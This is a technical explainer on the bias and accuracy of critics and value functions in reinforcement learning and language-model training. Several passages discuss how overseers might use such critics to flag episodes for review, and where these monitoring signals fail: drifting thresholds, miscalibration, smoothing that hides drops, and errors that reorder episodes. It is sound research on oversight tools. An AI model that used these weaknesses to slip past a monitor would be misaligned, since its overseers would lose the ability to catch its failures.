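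Critics overestimate when their training target uses the highest of several noisy action-value estimates, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that noise has pushed up. This is called maximisation bias, and it occurs even when each estimate is unbiased. If all the actions are equally good and the noise is independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two actions, about one with four, and 1.54 with ten.

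Overestimation also occurs when the errors don't follow a bell curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the bias with $m$ equally good actions is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or 0.6 for four actions. The paper also proves a minimum that holds even when the errors are not independent. If the errors in the $m$ estimates average zero and their mean square is $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, which is 0.58 for four actions and $C = 1$. The errors can come from any source, including random rewards, scarce data or a network that fits the values poorly.

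Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first account of the bias and noted that it is largest when all actions are equally good, which is when the choice of action matters least. The bias vanishes when one action is so much better than the others that noise cannot change which estimate is highest.

### How bootstrapping compounds the error

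Bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier states. Suppose each backup, meaning each update towards a later estimate, adds a bias of 0.1, and the discount is 0.9. A state one backup from the end of an episode is overestimated by 0.1. The state before it inherits nine-tenths of that and adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.19, and the next reaches 0.271. The bias $b$ settles where

$$b = 0.1 + 0.9\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 1.0$$

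If each backup adds a bias of 0.1, the total bias grows towards 10 with a discount of 0.99. With a discount of 0.9, in an episode that ends, the bias is 0.88 twenty backups from the end and 0.41 five backups from the end. A biased critic's estimates can therefore fall towards the end of an episode even when nothing has gone wrong.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the general formula. If training leaves an average TD error of $\delta_i$ at step $i$, the critic's estimate is

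$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\right]$$

In the cup example, too, the discounted TD errors added up to the return minus the first estimate. A leftover error of −0.1 per step is enough to produce the overestimate of 1.0.

Thrun and Schwartz saw errors accumulate in a simulated robot with five actions, which received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. No true value could exceed 1, yet one kind of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more. Even with the method that worked best, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. They calculated that, in the worst case, a robot with five actions and a 60-step path to the goal could tolerate errors of no more than about 0.009 in its value estimates.

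### Separating the choice from the evaluation

The bias can be large even without a neural network. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested a Q-learning agent on roulette, with 170 ways to bet $1 and the option of walking away, worth $0. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, and after 100,000 updates to every action, the agent's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced them to about $9.60. The bias was almost the same for every bet, but it ranked all of them above walking away, which was the right choice.

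Van Hasselt's remedy was to train two critics on separate experience. One picks the action it rates highest, and the other estimates that action's value. Because the second critic's errors are independent of the choice, its estimate is on average the true value of the chosen action. This true value can't exceed that of the best action, and it is lower whenever the first critic picks a worse one.

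In practice the two critics learn from each other's estimates, so they are never fully independent. A better policy also doesn't guarantee accurate values. In a small grid world, the double method found much better policies than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then tested DQN, a deep network trained by Q-learning to play Atari games from the screen. They compared its average estimates with the discounted returns its trained policies collected, and found that it overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they needed a logarithmic scale to plot the estimates, and the agent's scores fell as the overestimates grew. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Their alternative, Double DQN, uses a slightly older copy of the network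 as the second critic. Its estimates were much closer to actual returns, and the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of human level.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found the same bias in agents that control simulated robots. These agents have a continuous range of actions, so training involves no explicit maximum, but it still pushes the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. Fujimoto's team compared a critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes for two simulated walking robots. The critic's estimates in DDPG, a leading algorithm at the time, were clearly too high. Double DQN's method barely helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the network and its older copy were nearly identical. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated.

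To counter overestimation, TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Removing this step cut TD3's average return on a four-legged robot from 4,185 to 850, but raised it slightly on another robot, from 9,533 to 9,793.

The table compares the three rules in two simple cases, with independent standard normal noise in every estimate.

| Rule for valuing the next state | Average error, four actions all worth 0 | Average error, two actions worth 1 and 0 |
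|---|---|---|
| Take one critic's highest estimate | +1.03 | +0.20 |
| Choose with one critic, evaluate with the other | 0 | −0.24 |
| Choose with one critic, take the lower of both estimates | −0.13 | −0.58 |

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger knew that their rule could underestimate values, but they preferred this to overestimation. A policy favors overrated actions over underrated ones, so underestimates are less likely to spread through training. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several later experiments that confirmed the underestimation. An underestimate that is acceptable in training may still be a problem for an overseer, who could mistake it for a sign of trouble.

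### Actions missing from the data

An agent that can act while it learns has some protection against overestimation. If its critic overrates an action, the agent tries it and gets a lower return than predicted, which brings the estimate down. Offline learning removes this protection because developers train the agent on a fixed set of records.

Suppose the robot with the cup learns from recordings in which nobody ever threw the cup. Its critic still gives throwing a value, perhaps 1.4, although no return can exceed 1. A policy that follows the critic will throw the cup, and bootstrapping gives the previous step a target of 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, which is also impossible. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They find that it can also arise when the recordings misrepresent how often each outcome follows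 an action, or when training gives most weight to situations that the new policy rarely meets.

They trained DDPG agents offline on a simulated one-legged robot, using three sets of records:

- a million varied steps from an agent that explored heavily
- the experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time
- a million steps from an expert

All three offline agents performed much worse than the agents that had supplied their data, and their value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second case is the most striking. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, yet only the agent that collected the data had stable value estimates. Expert data didn't help either, because the offline agent soon moved to actions that the expert never took, and the data contained nothing to correct its overestimates of them.

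Extrapolation errors can be negative too, but a policy that favours actions with high estimated values will favour those with positive errors. An overseer who trains a critic on old records to judge a new agent faces the same risk whenever that agent acts differently from the policy that produced the records. Estimating the value of the original policy is safer because the records already include the returns that followed its actions.

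### Deliberate pessimism

One remedy is to restrict the policy to actions like those in the data, which is what Fujimoto, Meger and Precup did. Another is to make the critic distrust unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

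Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mu$ gives more weight to actions the critic rates highly, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of highly rated actions, and the second raises the values of actions in the data. The critic's estimate of the policy's value in each state is provably no higher than the true value if the penalty is strong enough, the policy changes slowly, and sampling error is negligible.

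The guarantee only protects against overestimation, so the estimate may be far too low. The paper also proves that the penalty makes the gap in estimated value between familiar actions and the ones it pushes down larger than the true gap. This is intentional, because it keeps the policy close to the data. But an overseer who uses a wide spread of Q to find critical states might flag a state only because one of the agent's options was unfamiliar.

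*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports another side effect when agents trained this way started to collect their own experience. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the critic's values were far below the true returns during offline training, then jumped when the agent began to act. Over the same period, the agent's success rate fell and then recovered.

Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 0.8 but the critic puts it at 0.1. The agent tries a worse action and gets 0.3. The worse action now looks better, so training shifts the policy towards it. Cal-QL prevents this by no longer pushing a value down once it falls below the value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the data. If the reference policy is worth 0.5, an action that returns 0.3 no longer looks like an improvement.

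Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. Nakamoto and colleagues call its values "calibrated", but they mean only that the values do not fall below this floor. In the example, any estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 would satisfy both the floor and the aim of staying below the true value, so the values need not match average returns. A sudden rise in value when an agent moves from offline training to real use may also reflect only the critic's return to a realistic scale.

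### Critics that only evaluate the current policy

PPO, which developers use for both robots and language models, trains its critic to predict how well the current policy will do, rather than how well the best action would do. Its target averages over the policy's own actions, so errors that are zero on average tend to cancel. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested this by adding such noise to the value estimates in this kind of target and in the kind that takes the maximum over actions. The learned values settled above the optimal ones with the maximising target and were less biased with the target that evaluated the policy.

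Language-model developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which causes another problem. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that such a copy gives low scores to the early part of a response because the response is incomplete. The estimate then rises as the response goes on, which makes the early tokens look better than they are. In their experiments, this led PPO to produce shorter answers, and its mathematics scores fell.

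Bootstrapping adds a second bias. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the target for a token $k$ steps earlier is $\lambda^k$. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the target for a token 100 steps from the end, and the rest of the target comes from the critic's own estimates. Yuan and colleagues corrected both problems by training the critic on full returns, first with the policy held fixed and then throughout PPO. Together, these changes raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0.

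Bootstrapped targets can also hide a critic's errors. Developers often track explained variance, but they may calculate it against the training target rather than actual returns. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) shows that with $\lambda = 0.99$ this figure quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. The target contained the critic's earlier predictions, so the figure partly compared the critic with itself. An overseer told that a critic has an explained variance of 0.95 should ask what the developers measured it against.

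Training on full returns removes the bootstrapping bias, but the critic then estimates the value of the policy that produced those returns, which may differ from the current one. If an agent passed 60% of its tasks when the critic last trained and passes 70% now, an otherwise perfect critic will underestimate by 10 points. If the agent has got worse, the critic will overestimate.

Full returns can also leave a critic's estimates too flat. When the only reward is a final $R$ and there is no discounting, every state in an episode of $T$ steps has the same target. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, split the average loss over an episode, where $\bar V$ is the critic's average prediction, into two parts:

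$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(V(s_t) - R)^2\big] = \big(\bar V - R\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t\big[V(s_t)\big]$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the episode, so it penalises any change in them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this penalty would do no harm, because the true value function would still have the lowest average loss. Real training falls short of those conditions. Li and colleagues tested critics in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the estimates became smoother and less accurate. A critic that smooths out differences between positions will tend to overestimate dangerous ones and underestimate safe ones, and *Start Classifying* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language-model critic. Smoothing may also hide the sudden drops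 that reviewers look for.

### How large the bias remains

Recent measurements show that overestimation is still common. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games and compared each prediction in the test episodes with the return that followed. On average, the agents overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the 2015 versions of DQN and Double DQN had scored zero. Returns vary so much in scale between games that the results are better evidence of how common the bias is than of how serious it is.

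A new method trains two sets of Q-values that learn from each other, as van Hasselt originally proposed. It reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. The less of the network the two sets shared, the lower their estimates were. Two fully separate networks often underestimated and scored 23% higher than Double DQN overall, while a network with shared hidden layers scored 31% higher. Developers who choose the higher-scoring version may therefore end up with the more biased critic.

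The bias also persists when several agents work together. *QSIM* (2026) measured it in StarCraft II battles for QMIX, a method that combines the agents' values into one joint estimate. QMIX's overestimates grew substantially during training. Replacing the maximum with an average over similar actions brought the estimates closer to the returns.

Even a critic that predicts returns well can be wrong about individual actions. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) examined critics for simulated firefighting agents by replaying the same moments with each of 20 possible actions. The critics' estimates tracked returns, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.97 in one group. Four critics from another group each had 64 test cases. In 19 to 47 of each critic's cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still gave credit to the choice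 of action.

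## How accurate are value estimates for language models?

Critics for language models predict fairly well whether a finished answer is right, at least on the kinds of problems they were trained on. They are less accurate partway through an answer, and they often fail to pick the best of several next steps. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and the reward depends only on that answer.

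With only that right-or-wrong reward and no discounting, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can estimate that probability without a critic by having the model complete the same partial answer many times. If 64 of 256 continuations end correctly, the value is about 0.25.

The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer by continuing from it, not the probability that the text so far is correct. A flawless start to a very hard problem can have a low value, and a mistake that the model usually corrects may hardly lower it. The value also depends on which model continues, so the same half-finished solution might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one.

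### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

*Start Classifying* used continuations to check critics from the PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model attempted each 2024 AIME problem 64 times. Cutting each attempt off at four points gave 7,680 partial answers, and the model then completed each one 256 times.

The standard critic outputs a single number and is trained to minimise its squared error. It overestimated the chance of success when failure was likely and underestimated it when success was likely. Where the true chance of success was above 0 but below one half, its Brier score was 0.296, while always predicting 50% would have scored no worse than 0.25.

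*Start Classifying* compares it with a categorical critic, which chooses among many small ranges of value, as Amin and colleagues' robot critic does. Training the categorical critic works as follows:

1. Divide the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins, each about 0.012 wide.
2. Centre a narrow bell curve on the observed return $y$, and give each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it.
3. Train the critic to output a probability for every bin that matches these shares.
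4. Multiply each bin's centre by its predicted probability and add up the results to get one value.

For a bin with centre $z_i$ and width $\Delta$, the target $q_i$, the training loss $L$ and the final value $\hat V$ are

$$q_i \propto \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i + \Delta/2 - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i - \Delta/2 - y}{\sigma}\right), \qquad L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i, \qquad \hat V = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

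Here $p_i$ is the critic's predicted probability for the bin, and $\sigma$, the width of the bell curve, is 0.009. Suppose an attempt is correct, so $y = 1$. The bin that contains 1 gets about 49% of the target probability, the bins just above and below it get 26% and 20%, and the next bins out share the rest. The range extends past 0 and 1 so that the curve has room on both sides of each outcome. If a quarter of the attempts that reach similar points succeed, the critic should learn to put about a quarter of its probability near 1 and the rest near 0, which averages to about 0.25.

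The categorical critic's Brier score was 19.4% better than the standard critic's, and its expected calibration error was 18.4% better. The largest gain was on partial answers with less than an even chance of success, where its Brier score was 0.121. Smoothing the target across bins seems to matter. When the researchers put the whole target in a single bin, the resulting policy averaged 14.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 15.9% for the policy trained with the standard critic and 18.7% for the one trained with the smoothed version. However, these scores measure the policies, so they are only indirect evidence of the critics' accuracy.

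Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The average advantages in *Start Classifying* imply that the standard critic gave successful attempts an average value of 0.77 and failed ones 0.60. For the categorical critic, the averages were 0.54 and 0.47. Despite the smaller gap, the categorical critic might rank attempts just as well if its estimates vary less within each group, but an overseer would need to measure the AUC to find out.

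The estimates also drift during training. The standard critic's average value for failed attempts rose from 0.10 at step 30 to 0.60 at step 300, so an alarm threshold that worked early on could miss most failures later.

### Choosing between next steps

To tell whether a model made a bad choice, an overseer needs a critic that can compare alternatives. VinePPO, a training method from 2025, has no critic and instead estimates the value of each part of an answer by generating several continuations from it. But in *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that generating the continuations makes training take much more compute. They tested whether critics could estimate these values instead.

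In one study, researchers generated several candidate next steps for the same partial answer, used continuations to find the best one, and counted how often a critic scored it highest. They compared a standard critic with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a value.

| Candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
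| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

With only two candidates, the standard critic was wrong about 40% of the time. The test is somewhat harsh because it counts a near miss the same as a bad mistake. Many next steps probably have almost the same value, so chance in the continuations can decide which one counts as best. Still, a standard critic's small preference for one step over another isn't enough to conclude that the model chose badly.

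### Can one pass through a network compute a value?

Shan and colleagues argue that standard critics struggle partly because they read a partial answer and produce a value in one forward pass, a single run through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that, in one pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input.

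Some value functions appear to be harder than that. Shan and colleagues cite a way of constructing decision problems whose values are P-complete, meaning they are as hard to compute as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers widely believe TC⁰ is weaker than P, though this is unproven. If they are right, no standard critic can compute those values exactly for inputs of every length, and adding parameters won't help. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the limit, because the network makes another pass for every token. With a polynomial number of reasoning tokens, a transformer can solve all the problems in P and no others.

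The argument concerns the worst case, and its constructed problems may have little in common with competition mathematics. An overseer also needs good approximations rather than exact values. The experiments are therefore more informative. Shan and colleagues froze one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, repeating each run ten times. The standard critics' errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply between runs. The generative critics had lower errors at every size, improved as they grew and varied less between runs.

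These results fit the theory but don't establish it. A generative critic also uses more computation for each estimate, and it keeps the part of the network that produces words, so it may make better use of what the model had already learned.

The generative critic's prompt states the size of the model it is judging and that model's recent average success rate. It then asks the critic to consider how hard the problem is, infer the model's ability from its partial solution, look for progress or errors, and finish with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the value $\hat v$. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

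$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. As with the Brier score, the expected reward is highest when $\hat v$ is the true probability of success.

GPT-5 was a poor critic. Its mean squared error was 0.129 when the prompt described the model being evaluated and 0.164 when it did not, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 could presumably follow the mathematics, but it had little information about how well this particular model would continue from a given point. An overseer therefore can't get accurate values just by asking a stronger model how likely an answer is to succeed, although the newest models may do better than GPT-5.

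Even the trained critics made large errors. On problems like those in training, the standard critic's mean squared error was 0.067 and the generative critic's was 0.053. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 26 and 23 percentage points, though some of this is noise in the continuations. The generative critic's lead was larger on less familiar problems, where its mean squared error was 53% lower than the standard critic's on AIME 2024 and 49% lower on GPQA, a set of science questions.

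Training a policy with a generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO. The eleven-point scale is also a problem for overseers when most episodes succeed. In the example of 1,000 episodes with a 94% pass rate, a well-calibrated critic would give many of them the same score, 9 or 10, so reviewers couldn't tell which to read first. Averaging several sampled scores would break some of the ties but would take more computation.

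### Showing the critic the solution

It takes fewer resources to help a critic by giving it information that the model doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues call the result a privileged value function. In their Sudoku task, the model fills in one cell per turn, and the critic is also given the completed grid. The critic can then compare the entries with the answer instead of working out whether they can lead to a valid solution, which would require solving much of the puzzle.

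Extra information can never make the best possible prediction worse. For a state $s$, extra information $z$ and return $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, z])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s])^2\big]$$

A proper Sudoku has only one solution, which is determined by the puzzle, so an ideal critic learns nothing new from the completed grid and the two sides are equal. The grid helps a real critic because real critics have limited computation, the same weakness that generative critics are meant to address. A real critic can also do worse with more information, for instance if the extra text is too long for it to use well.

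Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea with a 4-billion-parameter model. The privileged critic had higher explained variance than the ordinary one in every task, with the largest improvement in Sudoku. When the task was to predict programs' inputs and outputs, the critic saw three other responses to the same prompt and their rewards in place of a reference solution. Those responses and rewards are good evidence of how hard the task is for that model.

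During training, the extra information must not depend on what the model does later in the same attempt, because that would bias the policy's updates. An overseer who only ranks finished episodes can ignore this restriction. A harder problem is that reference solutions exist mainly for training tasks and planned audits, while in ordinary use, usually nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Does the value fall where the error occurs?

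Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, found that a PPO critic was good at judging whole answers but poor at locating errors within them. This limits its use to a reviewer who wants to find the mistake in a suspicious answer.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic's value at the last token of each answer from a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.881 and a calibration error of 0.061. When a similarly trained model was asked to state its own confidence, the AUC was 0.786 and the calibration error was 0.560.

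After training only on mathematics, the critic did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its AUC fell to 0.734, which is still better than chance, and its calibration error rose to 0.665. The model got only 3.1% of these questions right, yet a reviewer who accepted every answer with a value of at least 0.5 and rejected the rest would have made the wrong decision 76% of the time. In the example of 1,000 episodes a day, again assuming bell curves, a reviewer would find about 41 of the 60 bad episodes using a critic with an AUC of 0.881, and about 25 using one with an AUC of 0.734.

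In preliminary experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, the value within an answer fell when the model ran into a contradiction, resorted to guessing, or used up its token budget with little progress. It did not fall at the earlier mistake that had led to the contradiction. They attribute this to the critic being trained to predict the final result rather than to judge each step.

That may be only part of the explanation. Suppose a solution has an 80% chance of success just before a sign error. If the model usually corrects such errors, the true value might fall only to 75%, and an estimate that barely changed would be right. But the same estimate would be badly wrong if the model seldom corrects them, because the true value might then fall to 20%. Comparing the success rates of continuations sampled just before and just after each mistake would show how far the true value falls.

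Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report what looks like the opposite result. They studied activations inside the language model instead of a separate critic, and used "neuron" to mean a single number in a layer's list of activations. By analogy with the brain, they named "value neurons", which help predict whether the model will succeed, and "dopamine neurons", which help predict TD errors.

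To find dopamine neurons, the researchers split answers into paragraphs and used continuations to estimate the value at each break. The change in value from one break to the next is the TD error for that paragraph. They then trained a small network (a probe) to predict these changes from the model's activations, and kept the activations that the probe relied on most. In their plots, the activation of one such neuron, number 1,517 in the fifth layer, peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips at a logical flaw.

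The average results are weaker than the plots suggest. Across all layers of one model, the mean Spearman correlation between predicted and estimated TD errors was only 0.281, though some layers may do better. The test included only paragraphs in which the value changed by more than 0.3, and lowering that cutoff to 0.1 reduced the correlation to 0.152. Because the test left out paragraphs where the value changed little, it can't show how often the signal would dip when nothing was wrong.

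Results were more encouraging in a more practical test, where the model wrote four candidates for each next step and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when steps were chosen at random.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its value neurons. They set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Removing random neurons left it at 74.6%, and removing neurons that help to predict the next token left it at 76.4%. The closest comparison was Wanda, an existing method for identifying important neurons, which reduced accuracy to 65.8%. They then compared different kinds of task after removing value neurons from the second layer:

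| Test | Type of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These results show that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that they represent value. Reasoning answers tend to be much longer than factual ones, so a small disturbance at every token has more chances to cause a mistake. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the chosen neurons might matter only because their activations are unusually large. As a check, they removed several kinds of large or influential activation, and each removal did less damage than removing value neurons. They also thank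 Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but they don't report its results.

The two papers don't necessarily conflict. The critic that Wu and colleagues studied learned from final results, which don't show where an answer went wrong. The dopamine probe learned from continuations before and after each paragraph, so its training data did contain that information. Other critics' values have sometimes fallen at the point of a mistake. In one example from *Start Classifying*, the value drops sharply when the model commits to an incomplete list of cases. In another, from Shan and colleagues, a generative critic's value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model dismisses a valid solution.

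Researchers chose all of these examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how often a drop coincides with an error. A reviewer who finds a sudden drop should also read the steps before it, since the mistake may have come earlier.

### Scoring individual steps and whole attempts

Process reward models are meant to solve this problem by scoring every step. Shan and colleagues explain that the training labels come either from people or from continuations, and that the source affects what a calibrated score means. If people mark each step as right or wrong, a score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of steps with that score are correct. If the labels come from continuations, a score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of attempts succeed from that point, which makes the model a kind of critic.

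A model's confidence can be well calibrated for whole answers but poorly calibrated for the steps within them. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each claim in its solution, using only feedback on whether the final answer was right. One version multiplied these confidences to get a confidence for the whole answer. If a wrong solution has ten claims with a confidence of 80% each, the product is only 11%, which is sensible for the answer even though the confidence in every claim may be far too high. Another version used the lowest confidence of any claim, which encourages the model to identify its weakest step.

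On BeyondAIME, multiplying confidences gave a lower calibration error for whole answers than using the lowest confidence (0.166 compared with 0.220). For individual claims, with GPT-5 judging which were correct, using the lowest confidence gave both a lower calibration error (0.258 compared with 0.311) and a higher AUC (0.788 compared with 0.741). Neither version's confidence in a single step was accurate enough to accept as stated.

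Reward models that score whole attempts have a similar weakness. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two models that judge whether a coding agent has fixed a software problem. Using the models to choose the best of several attempts raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But one model's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of the other's. Reinforcement learning went smoothly with the better-calibrated model but eventually collapsed with the other.

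The training data had a large effect on calibration. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts while keeping the total fixed:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved when choosing the best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
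| 2 to 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The calibration error more than quadrupled between the first row and the last, while the AUC barely changed. Overseers may want to add extra failures to their training data because real ones are rare. A critic trained on such data may still rank episodes well, but reviewers would need to recalibrate it on ordinary episodes before using a fixed threshold.

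### Models trained without a critic

A model trained with GRPO has no critic for overseers to inspect. The average reward of a group of responses is a poor substitute because it estimates only the value of the prompt. Every token in a response therefore gets the same advantage, which doesn't show where an answer went wrong.

Venkatraman and colleagues say the field moved away from critics because they require extra engineering and because simpler methods succeeded, often working better when a critic fits poorly. But some of the comparisons may have been unfair to critics. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, the model that did most to popularise training without a critic, reported results for long answers with only two values of $\lambda$, 1 and 0.95, and 0.95 gives the final reward too little weight. Venkatraman and colleagues found that 0.99988 worked significantly better than 1 on a set of reasoning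 puzzles, and a coarse search would miss a value so close to 1.

Training a critic for oversight is easier in one respect, because a deployed model stays the same until its developers update it. The overseer can collect attempts with known results and fit a critic to them without the policy changing in the meantime, as Shan and colleagues did with their frozen model.

The overseer can also check whether the critic adds anything to a simple average. Venkatraman and colleagues combine the two in a method called TETHER:

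$$b = (1 - \rho)\,\bar R + \rho\,V(s)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and $\rho$ is the weight that best predicts the actual returns. A weight near 0 means that the critic contributes little. In their experiments, $\rho$ settled highest in Sudoku, the task where training with the critic alone had gone worst. They suspect that the critic was poor at first and held back the policy's early learning, even though its predictions later became useful. How well training with a critic goes is therefore an unreliable guide to the critic's final accuracy.

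A small probe on the model's own activations would need less compute than a full critic. Xu and colleagues found that the top value neurons in a model before reinforcement learning overlapped with those in two versions trained from it far more than chance would predict, so a probe may work even on a model that never had a critic. Estimates were less accurate before the models began answering, when value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two tests. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for one of the four models it beat the value neurons on both tests. At the end of the answer, the probes' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

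## When does a wrong value function flag the wrong episodes?

A value function can flag the wrong episodes when its errors vary enough between episodes to change their order. Otherwise, it can be wrong about every episode and still rank them all correctly. Even an accurate value function can flag the wrong episodes if it predicts returns for a reward, time span or policy other than the one that matters to reviewers.

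### Errors that leave the order intact

Suppose episode 1 has a lower true value than episode 2, so $V_1 < V_2$, and the critic's errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$. The critic reverses their order only if

$$e_1 - e_2 > V_2 - V_1$$

A constant bias cancels out when two episodes are compared, so it never changes their ranking. If the critic's errors are at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction, it cannot reverse the order of two episodes whose true values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

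A distortion that always turns a higher true value into a higher estimate also leaves rankings unchanged, as long as it is the same for every episode, but it can make a fixed threshold flag the wrong episodes. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to estimate, from the question alone, how likely a language model was to solve a mathematics problem. On 200 held-out questions, the critic gave about 0.5 to those the model almost never solved and about 0.8 to those it almost always solved. A reviewer who flagged values below 0.5 would have missed many of the first group, and a threshold of about 0.65 would have worked better.

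The Spearman correlation between this critic's estimates and the measured success rates was 0.664, so the critic ranked the questions only partly correctly. Ties explain some of the gap from a perfect correlation of 1, because most success rates were near 0 or 1. If half were exactly 0 and half exactly 1, a critic that separated the two groups perfectly but gave every question a different estimate would have a correlation of only 0.87.

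A critic can rank values correctly and still rank drops in value incorrectly. Suppose a critic outputs the square of the true value. A real drop from 0.95 to 0.80 appears as a drop of 0.26, while a larger real drop, from 0.40 to 0.20, appears as only 0.12. Similarly, a distortion of Q that preserves the best action in each state may get wrong which states have the widest spread of Q.

### Three episodes in the wrong order

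Rankings fail when a critic is much more wrong about some episodes than others.

| Episode | True value | Estimate | Error | Correct place on the list | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 | 2nd | 1st |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 3rd | 2nd |
| C | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 | 1st | 3rd |

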